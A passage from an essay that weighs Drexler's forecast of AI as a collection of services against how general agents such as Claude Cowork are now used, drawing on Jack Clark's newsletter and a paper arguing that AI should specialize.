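Judges also differ in how much weight they give to a forecast's general structure compared with its details. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Jack Clark (2026), who works at Anthropic, praises the structure, crediting Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of improving services rather than an "inscrutable independent agent". This services-first claim held. But Clark opens the same newsletter by describing agents that read thousands of research papers while he was out hiking, and Claude Cowork, which built a search tool for the newsletter's archive in under an hour. These are general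 models doing long jobs by themselves, which would have surprised someone who had planned for Drexler's specialists, even if the word "services" fits.

A few researchers still defend specialization. In a paper whose abstract appears in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv question whether even humans are truly general and call artificial general intelligence a flawed way to describe AI's future. They write in the title that AI "must embrace specialization", a recommendation that would hardly be necessary if developers were already specializing as Drexler had expected.
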